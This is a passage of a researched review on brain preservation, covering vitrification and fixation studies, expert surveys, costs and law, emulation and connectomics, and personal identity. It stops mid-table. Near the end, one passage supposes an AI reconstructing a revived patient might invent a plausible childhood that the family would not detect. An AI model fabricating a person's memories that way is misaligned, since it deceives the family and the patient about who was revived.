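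Surviving surgery is also different from surviving preservation. Chilling hippocampal tissue removes the tiny spines that carry many of its synapses, and warming brings them back in the same places. Since patients keep their memories through deep cooling, either the spines don't hold those memories or living cells use other molecules to rebuild the spines correctly. A chemically fixed brain can't do this rebuilding itself. So surgery shows that memories don't need continuous activity, but not that a map of the synapses would be enough to recover them.

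The most direct test of whether memory survives preservation used a worm, *C. elegans*. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026) describes worms that learned a behaviour and still showed it after researchers had cooled them to a glassy solid and revived them. One of the paper's authors ran that experiment, and nobody has replicated it independently. The worm has about 300 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

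Even an excellent preservation procedure would probably lose a patient's last memories, because short-term memory seems to depend much more than long-term memory on what the brain cells are doing at the time.

### Cooling without ice

Ordinary freezing ruins brain tissue because ice crystals distort the cells and break the connections between them. Cryonics organisations try to prevent this by replacing much of the water with antifreeze compounds called *cryoprotectants*. After death, a team washes out the blood, pumps increasingly concentrated cryoprotectant through the arteries, and cools the body or head for storage in liquid nitrogen. If enough cryoprotectant gets into the tissue, the tissue turns into a solid glass without forming ice, which is called *vitrification*. Molecules in the glass hardly move, so the tissue practically stops decaying.

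*Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdaş and colleagues, March 2026) provides the best evidence so far that mammalian brain tissue can work again after this treatment. The team, based in Germany, soaked slices of mouse brain about a third of a millimetre thick in rising concentrations of cryoprotectant, cooled them to −196 °C, and kept them cold for up to a week. After rewarming, the cells fired and their synapses passed signals. Repeated stimulation also strengthened those synapses, a change that many neuroscientists think underlies learning.

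The experiments also show why vitrification is difficult. The compounds are toxic, and the damage rises steeply with the dose. At the standard concentration of 59%, the tissue used about a fifth less oxygen than fresh tissue, but at 65% it used less than half as much. Cooling and rewarming had no further measurable effect on oxygen use. Slices plunged straight into liquid nitrogen could crack because different parts shrank at different speeds, so the team cooled them from below on a metal block.

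Whole brains were harder to preserve. Water can leave the brain through the walls of its blood vessels faster than cryoprotectants can enter, so the tissue dries out. When the team raised the concentration gradually, mouse brains shrank to less than half their normal weight and showed no response afterwards. Alternating full-strength cryoprotectant with a solution that contained none kept the brains at about 70% of normal weight. The team stored these brains at −140 °C for up to eight days and recovered electrical activity in slices of the hippocampus, but the procedure worked in only one attempt out of three.

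German and colleagues warn that even these results may reflect the best cases, because they excluded brains that showed no activity. They could watch the tissue for only a few hours, since brain slices die within 10 to 15 hours anyway. They also did not test whether any memory had survived. A human brain weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse's, so its centre cools and warms much more slowly, which gives ice more time to form.

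Greg Fahy and colleagues at 21st Century Medicine, a company that develops preservation methods, tried vitrification on larger brains. McKenzie's *Honey, I shrunk the brain* examines their 2026 preprint. Rabbit brains treated with the company's cryoprotectant showed no visible ice damage, but the tissue was so compressed that nobody could trace a single nerve fibre among its neighbours. Diluting the compound before examination made the cells look more normal, but diluting it further caused some neurons to burst. Fahy's group reports that it has since found a safe way to wash out all of the compound, but it has not published the evidence.

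The same preprint includes one human case, a 73-year-old man with terminal cancer. His brain was short of oxygen for two days before he died, and the team began pumping in cryoprotectant three hours after his death. Samples from the surface of his brain stayed in liquid nitrogen for four years. Electron microscopes showed synapses and what looked like intact membranes, but the tissue had shrunk severely. Cells in some samples regained their ordinary shapes after partial rehydration, but the team examined those samples only with light microscopes, which cannot show whether the wiring is intact.

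### Fixing the brain before cooling it

The other method, fixation, uses chemicals such as formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde, which bind proteins to one another and hold the cell's parts in place. Neuroscientists have long used it to prepare tissue for microscopes. Fixation stops decay within minutes wherever the chemicals reach, but it also kills the cells by any present medical standard. Warming alone could not revive a fixed brain, so revival would require molecular repair or a computer model of the brain.

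Providers can leave a fixed brain in a refrigerator or freezer, or cool it much further. In 2015 Aurelia Song, who then published as Robert McIntyre, and Fahy combined fixation with vitrification at 21st Century Medicine. They called the method *aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation*:

1. With the animal under deep anaesthesia, the researcher connects a pump to the arteries that supply the brain.
2. The pump washes out the blood and replaces it with glutaraldehyde, which fixes the brain.
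3. The pump adds cryoprotectant over several hours. Fixed tissue doesn't decay in the meantime, so the concentration can rise slowly enough to avoid severe shrinkage.
4. The researcher cools the brain to −135 °C, at which it is a solid glass.

Song used this method to win two prizes from the Brain Preservation Foundation, for a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018. The main prize required the pattern of connections in a whole large mammal's brain to survive in a form that could last more than a century. *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images* records that Kenneth Hayworth, the neuroscientist who started the foundation, watched the fixative enter the arteries of a live rabbit and saw the brain go into cold storage and come out solid the next day.

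Hayworth watched the pig's brain warm up, looked for ice damage as Song cut it apart, and took thin sections away to examine with an electron microscope. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* describes one detailed scan from each of four sections, at places chosen more or less at random. Synapses looked as good as those in ordinary laboratory samples, and nerve fibres appeared traceable. The most obvious flaw was clumps of fat molecules inside cells, which did not seem to hide the wiring. Scans of several other places looked similar.

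The foundation's published three-dimensional scans of the pig cover less than a ten-thousandth of a cubic millimetre, or roughly a billionth of the brain. A small random sample can be good evidence of general quality, but it could easily miss a damaged patch. Nobody followed a fibre from one side of the brain to the other. The scans also could not show the individual proteins that help set a synapse's strength. Researchers expect fixation to hold most of these proteins in place, although some studies have found that it changes the shape of fine structures compared with very rapid freezing. Most importantly, the prizes tested only whether the structure survived, not whether anyone could read a memory from it or revive the animal.

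### The minutes after the heart stops

Song's original method can't be used on a patient who has already died, because it starts while the heart is beating. Once blood stops flowing, it quickly becomes difficult to pump anything through the brain. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mechanical perfusion in brain banking*. The blood clots and the vessels tighten. Fluid from around the brain begins to seep into the tissue within two or three minutes, and the seepage peaks at about seven minutes. Support cells then swell and squeeze the smallest vessels shut. Any tissue the preservative doesn't reach continues to decay.

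| Delay before the pump starts | Brains examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rabbit and pig, for the prizes | Wiring appears traceable wherever researchers looked |
| 5 minutes | Laboratory studies from 1936 and 1966 | Flow already begins to worsen |
| 10–15 minutes | Rabbits, in a 1968 study | Patchy, with no flow in some areas |
| Up to about 14 minutes | Pigs, in Nectome's 2026 study | Wiring appears traceable in the samples, with a revised method |
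| About 90 minutes | A man who died of motor neurone disease | Some regions received no fixative, and the rest is not traceable |
| Often more than a day | 77 human donors | Patchy in nearly every brain |

Song now leads Nectome, a company in Vancouver, Washington, that wants to sell preservation. Her team first hoped it could wait up to two hours after death to preserve a brain, which would have allowed it to work with ordinary hospices. She changed her mind when she saw images of brains preserved after such delays. The team then developed a faster procedure, in which the patient takes a blood thinner beforehand and surgeons connect the pump as soon as a doctor declares death. In pigs, the surgery took as little as four and a half minutes.

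Future Timeline (2026) summarised Nectome's results from a preprint in March. Pigs' brains kept their fine structure if fixation began within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest. In another pig, a delay a few minutes longer left large areas of the brain poorly preserved. The study did not recover electrical activity or memories. Nectome proposes to store brains at around −35 °C.

Nectome also invited an outsider to check its work. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports AI safety projects financially, watched Song's team preserve a rat five minutes after its heart stopped. The team kept half of the brain at −32 °C and the other half in an oven at 60 °C for about twelve hours to test how stable it was. Critch chose slices at random, had a university laboratory scan them, and concluded with help from neuroscientists that the wiring was traceable in both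 halves. Nectome received a $550,000 investment on his recommendation. The test was stricter than if Nectome had chosen the images itself, but it involved only one rat, and a rat's brain is much easier to reach with chemicals than a person's.

The evidence from people is much less encouraging. The man listed in the table was 46, had chosen an assisted death and donated his body to research. Song calls his the best-preserved whole human brain she has seen, but she and Hayworth both judged that its wiring could not be traced.

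Garrood and colleagues tried to pump fixative through the brains of donors who had often been dead for more than a day. Longer delays were associated with worse results on visual inspection, but the link was not statistically clear in CT scans. In many samples, the larger vessels had cleared while the capillaries beside them were still full of blood. A brain can therefore look well preserved on its surface or in a scan even when preservation has failed at the scale that matters for memory. Sparks, who founded a preservation provider, co-authored the paper reporting these discouraging results.

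Some of the brain's structure can survive a delay between death and preservation. Another way to fix a brain is to remove it and soak it in preservative, which avoids the blocked vessels. *Preservation of cellular structure via immersion fixation in brain banking* (2025) found visible synapses in brains preserved this way. Researchers could also trace insulated nerve fibres from one image to the next in brains preserved up to 27 hours after death. But the tissue contained empty bubbles and damaged insulation. The finding applies mainly to the surface, because the chemical soaks in slowly from the outside. Insulated fibres are also easier to follow than the fine, bare branches where most synapses lie. No one knows whether someone with far better technology could work out the original structure from damaged tissue.

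### What neuroscientists and doctors think

Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists about brain preservation. Their main question was how likely it was that a laboratory animal's brain, successfully preserved by Song and Fahy's method and then maintained indefinitely, "would retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41%.

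The researchers then asked a harder question, whether anyone could in theory build a computer model of the brain that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40% if the modellers had only the preserved brain and recordings from other animals, and 62% if researchers had also recorded the activity of that animal's own brain cells.

A year later the same authors surveyed American doctors. They described an elderly patient with a healthy mind who had wanted preservation, had a cardiac arrest, and was preserved within minutes, and whose scans and biopsies showed an intact brain, down to the synapses and the positions of key molecules. The doctors gave a median probability of 25.5% that the brain still held "a significant amount" of the information behind the patient's long-term memory and personality, so that technology might be able to revive the patient, even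 if only in the distant future.

| | Neuroscientists | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 33 experts on the physical basis of memory and 279 people listed in the programmes of a neuroscience conference | 150 primary care doctors and 184 specialists |
| Response rate | 12.1% of the experts and 7.3% of the conference group | Unknown, because doctors found the survey on a website or by email |
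| Payment | $75 for experts and $20 for the others | $28 for primary care and $43 for specialists |
| Told the subject beforehand? | Only that it was about memory | Yes, the title mentioned preservation |
| Median answer | 41% | 25.5% |

The neuroscientists' answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so relatively few of them held a view near the median. The memory experts gave a median of 30%, against 50% for the conference group, though with so few experts this difference could be chance. Most of the people invited did not reply. The invitation did not mention preservation, so people's views on it could not have affected whether they opened the survey. Those views may have affected who finished it, since about a quarter of those who started did not.

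Selection bias is a bigger concern among the doctors, because they knew the survey's subject in advance. Doctors who already knew more about preservation gave higher estimates, perhaps because the evidence is persuasive, or because enthusiasts are more likely to read about it. Even in this group, 47% found eventual revival implausible, and only 28% found it plausible.

The wording matters more than the sampling, because both questions assume a well-preserved brain. Neither figure is therefore the chance that a person preserved today will wake up. Suppose only one preservation in five preserves the brain that well, and the others keep too little to be useful. A doctor who answered 25% would then put a newly preserved patient's chance of keeping the necessary information at about 5%. To wake up, the patient would also need decades of safe storage, a working method of revival, and somebody willing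 to use it.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that 25.5% is similar to the success rates of some accepted emergency treatments. For example, about 22% of people who receive CPR after their hearts stop outside hospital survive long enough to be admitted. They acknowledge that the CPR figure comes from counting patients, while theirs comes from asking doctors to guess about something that has never been done.

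### The case against

The main scientific objection is that good pictures of synapses do not show that a memory is still there. In a survey of neuroscientists, 46% agreed that at least one specific memory could in principle be read from a snapshot of an entire brain, including its molecules, but 32% disagreed. Nearly half thought that researchers might also need to measure changing activity, which a preserved brain no longer has.

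Patients can recover from surgery in which that activity stops, as a defender can point out, but their living cells restart it. Anyone trying to revive a fixed brain would have to infer how each cell had behaved from what remained of its structure. This is harder than preserving the structure, and the surveys suggest that experts disagree sharply about whether it is possible. The disagreement could shrink quickly if researchers trained an animal and preserved its brain, and others who didn't know about the training worked out from the brain what the animal had learned.

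Costandi (2026) objects more broadly in *Afterlife*, an article in *New Humanist*, that preserving the fine structure of a human brain is already a major technical challenge, and that the later stages are harder and raise unsolved questions about consciousness. One doctor in the survey similarly doubted that anyone could restore something they do not understand. Doctors often use treatments without fully understanding them, so ignorance alone doesn't show that revival is impossible, but it is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of the chance of revival.

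The service is also unusual because neither the customer nor the provider can see whether it has worked. Bad surgery shows in patients who don't recover, but preserved patients all look the same from outside the storage tank. Electron microscope images of random samples from each brain would at least reveal the worst failures. McKenzie argues for objective measures like this, and he applies one in his review of the vitrification work by researchers whose aims he shares.

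Some doctors worried about offering false hope, while others thought even a small chance could comfort a dying patient. In the survey, 58% agreed that discussing preservation and helping a patient get it could be part of compassionate care, and 20% disagreed. For someone who would otherwise certainly die, a small chance may be worth a large sum, but only if the provider is honest about how small it is and the patient doesn't give up good weeks of life to improve the odds.

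### Numbers, prices and the law

Very few of the roughly 60 million people who die each year choose preservation. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues report that several hundred people have been preserved worldwide and thousands more have signed up, though these counts come from a 2019 paper. Those signed up include a group in Britain. In *The Brits Paying To Be Frozen After Death*, Rowlands (2026) recommends an article by a journalist who recently attended the group's training camp.

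Surveys suggest much more interest than these numbers do. Gillett, Brame and Kendziorra (2021) questioned 1,487 people for *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation*. Of these, 20% were interested in signing up and 6% said they had decided to be preserved. If 6% of all American internet users had made arrangements, there would be more than ten million of them, so saying yes in an online survey evidently shows much less commitment than signing a contract. All three authors also worked for the European Biostasis Foundation, which promotes cryopreservation.

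Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* page lists chemical fixation of the brain at $45,000, or $36,000 for long-term members, with no joining fee. Most of the money pays for technicians to reach the patient quickly anywhere in the continental United States. Preserving the whole body costs $100,000. Nectome took a $10,000 deposit in 2018 from Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, who was the 25th person on its waiting list. Costandi reported that the company still did not provide the service as of October 2026.

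The law prevents patients from having the procedure that worked best in animals. As far as Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues know, no country allows a team to start the procedure before the heart has stopped, even if the patient is dying and has asked for it. Pumping fixative into a living person would kill them, and prosecutors could treat it as an unlawful killing. Among the doctors surveyed, 44% thought it should be legal to start once assisted-dying drugs had made the patient unconscious, while 29% opposed this. A larger share, 71%, supported allowing doctors to give a dying patient a blood thinner to improve preservation.

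Nectome proposes to work within existing assisted-dying laws. A terminally ill patient takes the prescribed drugs, a doctor declares death, and the surgeons begin immediately. Planning the death this way is probably the only way for a team to start reliably within 14 minutes. Hoodline's *portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports that ethicists think pairing assisted death with a commercial service could strain the purpose of Oregon's law and make consent harder to judge. A patient who believes that an earlier, planned death offers a better chance of revival has a reason to die sooner, and the company that encourages this belief would be paid to preserve the patient's brain.

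Garrood and colleagues note that a long decline with little oxygen can inflame blood vessels and cause clots before the heart stops, so even a surgical team that starts soon afterwards may not preserve the brain well. Assisted dying is also unavailable in most countries, and Oregon allows it only for terminally ill adults who can still decide for themselves. Someone who dies in a car crash or of a sudden heart attack can't arrange for a team to be there, and a person with advanced dementia can no longer consent.

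## Could a preserved person ever be revived?

No one can revive a preserved person today, but no one has shown that revival is impossible. The two proposed methods are to repair the original brain until it works again, and to scan it and run a detailed computer model of it, known as *whole-brain emulation*. Both are far beyond present technology, and neither would work if the brain no longer held the information behind the person's memories and character.

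### Repairing the original brain

To revive a brain that was vitrified without fixation, doctors would have to undo the damage from illness and lack of oxygen, the toxic effects of the cryoprotectants, the severe shrinkage, and any cracks or ice. They would also have to cure whatever killed the patient. If only the head was stored, the patient would also need a new body.

A few organs have survived vitrification. In 2009 Greg Fahy's team at 21st Century Medicine reported vitrifying, rewarming and transplanting a rabbit kidney. The rabbit that received it had no other kidney and lived for 48 days, until the team ended the experiment. In 2023 a group at the University of Minnesota reported that rat kidneys worked after transplant when they had spent up to 100 days in cold storage. The group warmed the kidneys quickly and evenly by filling their blood vessels with iron particles and heating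 the particles with a magnetic field.

The best results for brain tissue are the mouse slices that regained electrical activity for a few hours and the worms that still showed a learned behaviour. No whole mammal has survived vitrification. In the 1950s Audrey Smith and James Lovelock revived hamsters after much of the water in their bodies had turned to ice, but the animals had cooled only to around freezing point, far too warm for long storage.

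A brain is also a harder case than a kidney. A kidney can lose some of its cells and still filter blood, and a patient whose kidneys fail can receive a donor's. But a patient who wants to keep their memories needs their own brain, with most of its connections intact.

Chemical fixation makes repair even harder. Glutaraldehyde bonds a cell's enzymes, channels and internal skeleton into a single mesh. Restarting the cell would require cutting those bonds without breaking the proteins, replacing the proteins that couldn't be freed, and restoring the right balance of salts across every membrane. The same repairs would be needed for 86 billion neurons and their support cells, and a neuron that restarted before its blood supply worked would soon die again. Laboratories can partly undo the weaker bonds that formaldehyde forms, but only with heat that no living cell would survive. Advocates of repair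 usually imagine molecule-sized machines working through the cold tissue, but nobody has built such a machine.

Patients face a trade-off between vitrification alone, which leaves cells closer to their living state, and fixation, which keeps the connections between them easier to trace. Fixation is not a drawback for emulation, because researchers already fix a brain before mapping it.

### What an emulation needs

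Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match what a brain does, whereas an emulation has to match it by reproducing the causes inside the brain, at some chosen level of detail. For a preserved patient, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Researchers cut the fixed brain into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each one.
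2. Software follows every neuron from image to image, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or *connectome*.
3. Researchers work out how each cell and synapse behaves, for example how much input makes a cell fire and how long it takes to recover.
4. They run the model and connect it to a real or simulated body, so that it has something to sense and move.

Slicing destroys the brain, so repair can't be a fallback if emulation fails. The plan also lacks recordings of brain activity, which Zanichelli and colleagues treat as indispensable. They want researchers to record from the animal while it is alive, both to set the model's parameters and to check its predictions, but a preserved patient's brain has no activity left to record.

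*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) lists what any brain emulation must include: the wiring, some cells other than neurons, modulating chemicals such as hormones, accurate activity, and changes in the wiring as the brain learns. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

### What researchers have mapped

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | Neurons recorded together |
|---|---|---|---|
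| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten maps of the brain or whole animal | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain, partly checked | Up to about a million |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain, with 104 neurons fully checked | Small patches in patients |

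The fruit fly is the most complex animal with a complete wiring map. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of a female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) added a male's brain and nerve cord. Its preprint reported 166,691 neurons, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) describes the map as the largest of any brain to date.

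Even a map of this kind has gaps. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps the brain and nerve cord of a single female fruit fly together. After 155 people spent about 38.6 person-years correcting the software's tracing, the researchers could identify the cells on both sides of only 18% of the detected synapses. Many of the rest are on fine branches that nobody has yet traced to a known cell.

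*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes MICrONS, the largest project in the mouse to combine a map of the brain's wiring with recordings of its activity. The paper quotes Francis Crick, who wrote in 1979 that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. MICrONS came close to providing both. The researchers showed a mouse film clips and moving patterns while recording about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex. They then cut the same tissue into nearly 28,000 slices over 12 days, with people watching the machine in shifts. Five electron microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices, which contained more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. People have fully corrected the reconstructions of only some of the neurons.

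Newer methods may make this much faster. In *expansion microscopy*, researchers soak tissue in a gel that swells up to twenty times in each direction, so an ordinary light microscope can show details that used to need an electron microscope. They can also attach glowing labels to particular proteins in the swollen tissue. The non-profit E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which works like a barcode and helps software recognise pieces of the same cell. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER rejects joins that don't look like real neurons, and Schons reports that it cuts human checking by a factor of about 80.

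### Simulated flies

A wiring diagram can predict some behaviour on its own. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a model in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The model also identified grooming circuits, and its predictions matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But most of the simulated neurons were inactive during the test, and the model did not reproduce flight, courtship or learning.

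In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated fly body, and its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A video released by the company shows the simulated fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and eating.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) makes a more modest claim. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensations from the body to the brain model, reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands out of the brain, and turns that activity into instructions such as "walk forward" or "groom". Software that other researchers had trained to imitate flies then moves the legs. The engineers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. The fly's visual activity, which fills much of the video, hardly affects its behavior. The brain model has no learning, hunger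 or hormones.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script telling the fly to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk could replace the whole brain model and produce much the same video. Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering and co-wrote the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the fly is "not a full blown copy" (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*).

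In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) tested how much a realistic walk proves about the brain behind it. They connected the worm's wiring to a fly's body, although a worm has no legs and a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than a worm has neurons. The team randomly assigned signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons, then trained a separate network to convert the worm's output into leg movements. The creature walked like a fly. Since all the learning took place in the added network, the team thinks a randomly wired brain would have done as well.

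The same problem would be worse with people. Software can already imitate how a person writes, so sounding right to the family would be weak evidence that a revived patient had the original person's memories. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model would probably invent something plausible if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, whereas a true emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

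### From structure to function

The main scientific obstacle is inferring how a brain behaves from its structure. A chemically fixed brain can supply some, but not all, of the information needed to model it.

| What the model needs | What a fixed brain can show |
|---|---|
| Which cells connect | Visible where preservation is good and the tracing is correct |
| Whether a synapse excites or inhibits | Software can predict this from electron microscope images of fly synapses |
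| How strong each synapse is | Its size gives a clue, and labelled receptors could give more |
| Which channels and receptors each cell has | Electron microscopes show very little; labels in expanded tissue can show some |
| Signals that travel outside synapses | Not visible in the wiring; a map of the chemicals and their receptors might help |
| How a cell responds to its inputs | Researchers must infer it from living cells of a similar type |
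| What the cells were doing at death | Mostly lost |

A wiring diagram leaves out much of what is needed to emulate a nervous system, even a worm's. Researchers published the first connectome of the worm C. elegans in 1986, assembled from several animals, and forty years later nobody has a full emulation. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl but does not learn or follow smells and temperatures the way real worms do. Its builders lacked measurements for most of the worm's ion channels and had to borrow values from other species.

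Sceptics often cite the worm as proof that a connectome isn't enough. Schons replies that scientists never had the data they needed. A crawling worm bends and twists so much that software loses track of its neurons, and the best recordings of freely moving worms cover less than a third of them.

That reply is a reasonable defence of emulation research, but it offers less hope to a preserved person, because researchers can never record from the patient as they can from more worms. One of the experiments that Zanichelli and colleagues review also found a problem that better tracing would not fix. Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons with light and measured the response across 23,433 pairs of cells. Signals often spread in ways the wiring did not predict, partly because neurons release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. The worm has more than 300 small proteins that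 can act as these signals.

Fixation may hold these chemicals and their receptors in place. The worm results are therefore evidence that wiring alone wouldn't be enough to revive someone, and a reason to preserve and map molecules too.

Some evidence suggests that function can be predicted from structure. Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the fly's visual system from its wiring and trained it to detect motion. Without fitting the model to recordings of the neurons, they correctly predicted the responses of many cell types. In the MICrONS mouse, cells that respond to similar images are more likely to connect to each other, both within and across several areas of visual cortex. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) does the reverse, using a model of the cells' responses to predict features of their anatomy.

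Revival requires making the opposite inference accurately for one individual. A rule that holds for most cells of a type may be enough to build a typical mouse's visual system, but it would not restore a particular mouse's memory of a maze if that memory lies in how its synapses differ from the rule.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn the rules in small animals, where researchers can record the activity, wiring and molecules of the same individual, and then apply them to larger brains. If that works, scientists could study living volunteers and donated brains to learn what a given kind of human synapse does, then use what they learned to model a preserved patient's brain. They would still have to find out which molecular details matter. Schons warns that a model might need hundreds of different labels per neuron.

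### Reading a memory from dead tissue

The most useful test would be to read a memory from a preserved brain. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes emulation, describes a prize programme it runs with the Brain Preservation Foundation. Four promising papers each receive $25,000, and a further $100,000 prize, which nobody has won, is for the first team to decode a "non-trivial" memory from static data such as a connectome.

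In the experiments that made a mouse recall a memory, researchers had labelled the relevant cells while the animal was learning, so they knew where to look. A team working on a preserved patient would not have these labels. A blind test on a mix of trained and untrained animals would imitate this. Correctly telling whether an animal had been trained would be a modest success, but working out which of twenty mazes it had learned would be much stronger evidence that the tissue holds specific memories and that people can read them.

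A failure would be harder to interpret, because the memory might be gone or the researchers might not yet understand the code. A success in a laboratory animal fixed while its heart was still beating would be weak evidence about a patient whose preservation began hours after death.

### Costs and dates

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging the brain would cost $200–300 million, and correcting the tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks the newer methods could do it in about five years for $100 million. Most of the saving comes from automating the corrections, so the new estimate depends on tools that nobody has yet used on a whole mouse brain.

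A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on fish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total to $86 billion. The brain images alone would take up at least two zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

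Computing power is less of a problem. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons, roughly as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran 120 times slower than a real brain. But the researchers had guessed the wiring from a medical scan far too coarse to show individual cells, so the model wasn't a copy of any particular person's brain.

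| Milestone | Schons's estimate | How wrong it might be |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate emulation of a fly or larval fish | Three to eight years, with about $100 million | Depends on funding and some new methods |
| First convincing mouse | 2030s, about $1 billion | Ten times the cost and ten more years |
| First human | Late 2040s, tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 more years |

On these figures, the first human emulation could come in the late 2040s or near the end of the century. But according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, much of the fly neuroscience community thought that uploading even a fly was probably decades away. The estimates differ partly because "uploading" implies copying a particular fly with everything it has learned, while Schons is forecasting something less.

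Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because they will combine data from many individuals. Reviving a particular person is a further step, and Schons gives no date for it. Revival would also have to become far cheaper. If copying one brain cost $20 billion, the price would have to fall by a factor of 100,000 to reach $200,000.

These delays matter less to preserved patients than to anyone else. If the storage holds, a patient loses nothing by waiting until 2150 instead of 2050. The neuroscientists' median estimate of a 40% chance that an animal's memories could be emulated from its preserved brain was also about what is possible in theory, with no deadline.

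### Could a superintelligence do it?

Supporters of preservation often argue that if superintelligence can end ageing, it can probably also revive preserved people, because both tasks require a deep understanding of cells and very fine control over them. They say that people who expect an AI to rebuild an 80-year-old's arteries should not assume it will be unable to revive a well-preserved brain.

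This is a good argument about labour, cost and scientific ignorance. Tracing neurons is slow because people have to check the results, and software is already taking over that work. The rules that connect structure to function are facts about living brains, so a capable AI could discover them by experiment even if no human ever does. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the timetable much, because it can't speed up the chemistry of preparing tissue. But that counts only against quick revival, since preserved patients can wait.

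Ageing research has an advantage over emulation because doctors can treat living patients, see how they respond, and adjust the treatment. The patients' own cells also do much of the healing. With emulation, there is one brain to scan and no living original to compare with the result.

Intelligence also can't recover information that no longer exists. Suppose ten synapses in a patient's brain were each equally likely to be strong or weak, and decay has removed every trace of which was which. Then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different brains would have left the same remains. Any guess about all ten synapses has a one in 1,024 chance of being right, however intelligent the guesser is.

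Information lost from a destroyed synapse can sometimes be inferred from the synapses that survive. Suppose the ten synapses came in five pairs, that the two in each pair always had the same strength, and that decay destroyed only one of each pair. A present-day scientist who didn't know this rule would find half of the information missing, but an AI that discovered the rule could restore all of it. Real brains probably contain many such regularities, so tissue that looks hopeless under today's microscopes may still hold a recoverable memory. Even an AI that knew all these regularities couldn't recover a memory if too little of the tissue's structure survived to infer the rest.

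No one knows where preserved brains fall between these cases. If surgeons chemically fixed a brain within minutes, the pieces may hardly have moved. If it lay warm for a day, enzymes have been digesting the fine branches and there may be nothing left to match, so the argument from superintelligence is much stronger for the first patient than for the second. For both patients, the argument is no reason to accept poor preservation now in the hope of more advanced repair later.

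Letters, recordings and relatives' memories could fill some of the gaps. For the rest, an AI could invent a childhood that fits everything known about the patient, and the patient's family might never notice. A patient could guard against this by leaving a sealed list of private memories that are recorded nowhere else. If the revived person could describe them before anyone opened the list, that would be good evidence that the memories came from the brain.

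## Would the revived person be the same person?

Philosophers disagree about whether a revived person would be the person who died, and many would give different answers for a repaired brain, an emulation and a mind rebuilt from records. Suppose a woman dies of cancer in 2040 and somebody with her memories wakes up cured in 2100. She has received the cure late only if that person is her, or is related to her in some other way that makes the benefit hers. Otherwise she never got the cure, and someone new got a long life. This difference matters a great deal on a person-affecting view but hardly at all on the total view.

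The question is whether the patient and the person who wakes are one person or two. This is different from asking whether the patient would have changed. When people say that a war or a divorce made someone a different person, they don't mean that the earlier person died and another took over the body.

### What makes a later person you?

Four theories of personal identity are relevant to revival:

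- On the *organism view*, you are a human animal, and you last as long as that animal does, whatever happens to your memories.
- On the *brain view*, you last as long as your brain does, provided it can still support your mental life.
- On the *psychological view*, you are whoever inherits your memories, beliefs and character through a chain of causes. On its broad version, which the table uses, that chain can run through a computer file.
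- On the *further-fact view*, bodily and mental links are only evidence that you have survived. What settles the matter is something else, such as an immaterial soul.

| | Repaired brain | Emulation of a scanned brain | Mind rebuilt from records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organism view | Yes for a whole body, doubtful for a head alone | No | No |
| Brain view | Yes, if enough of the original brain remains | No | No |
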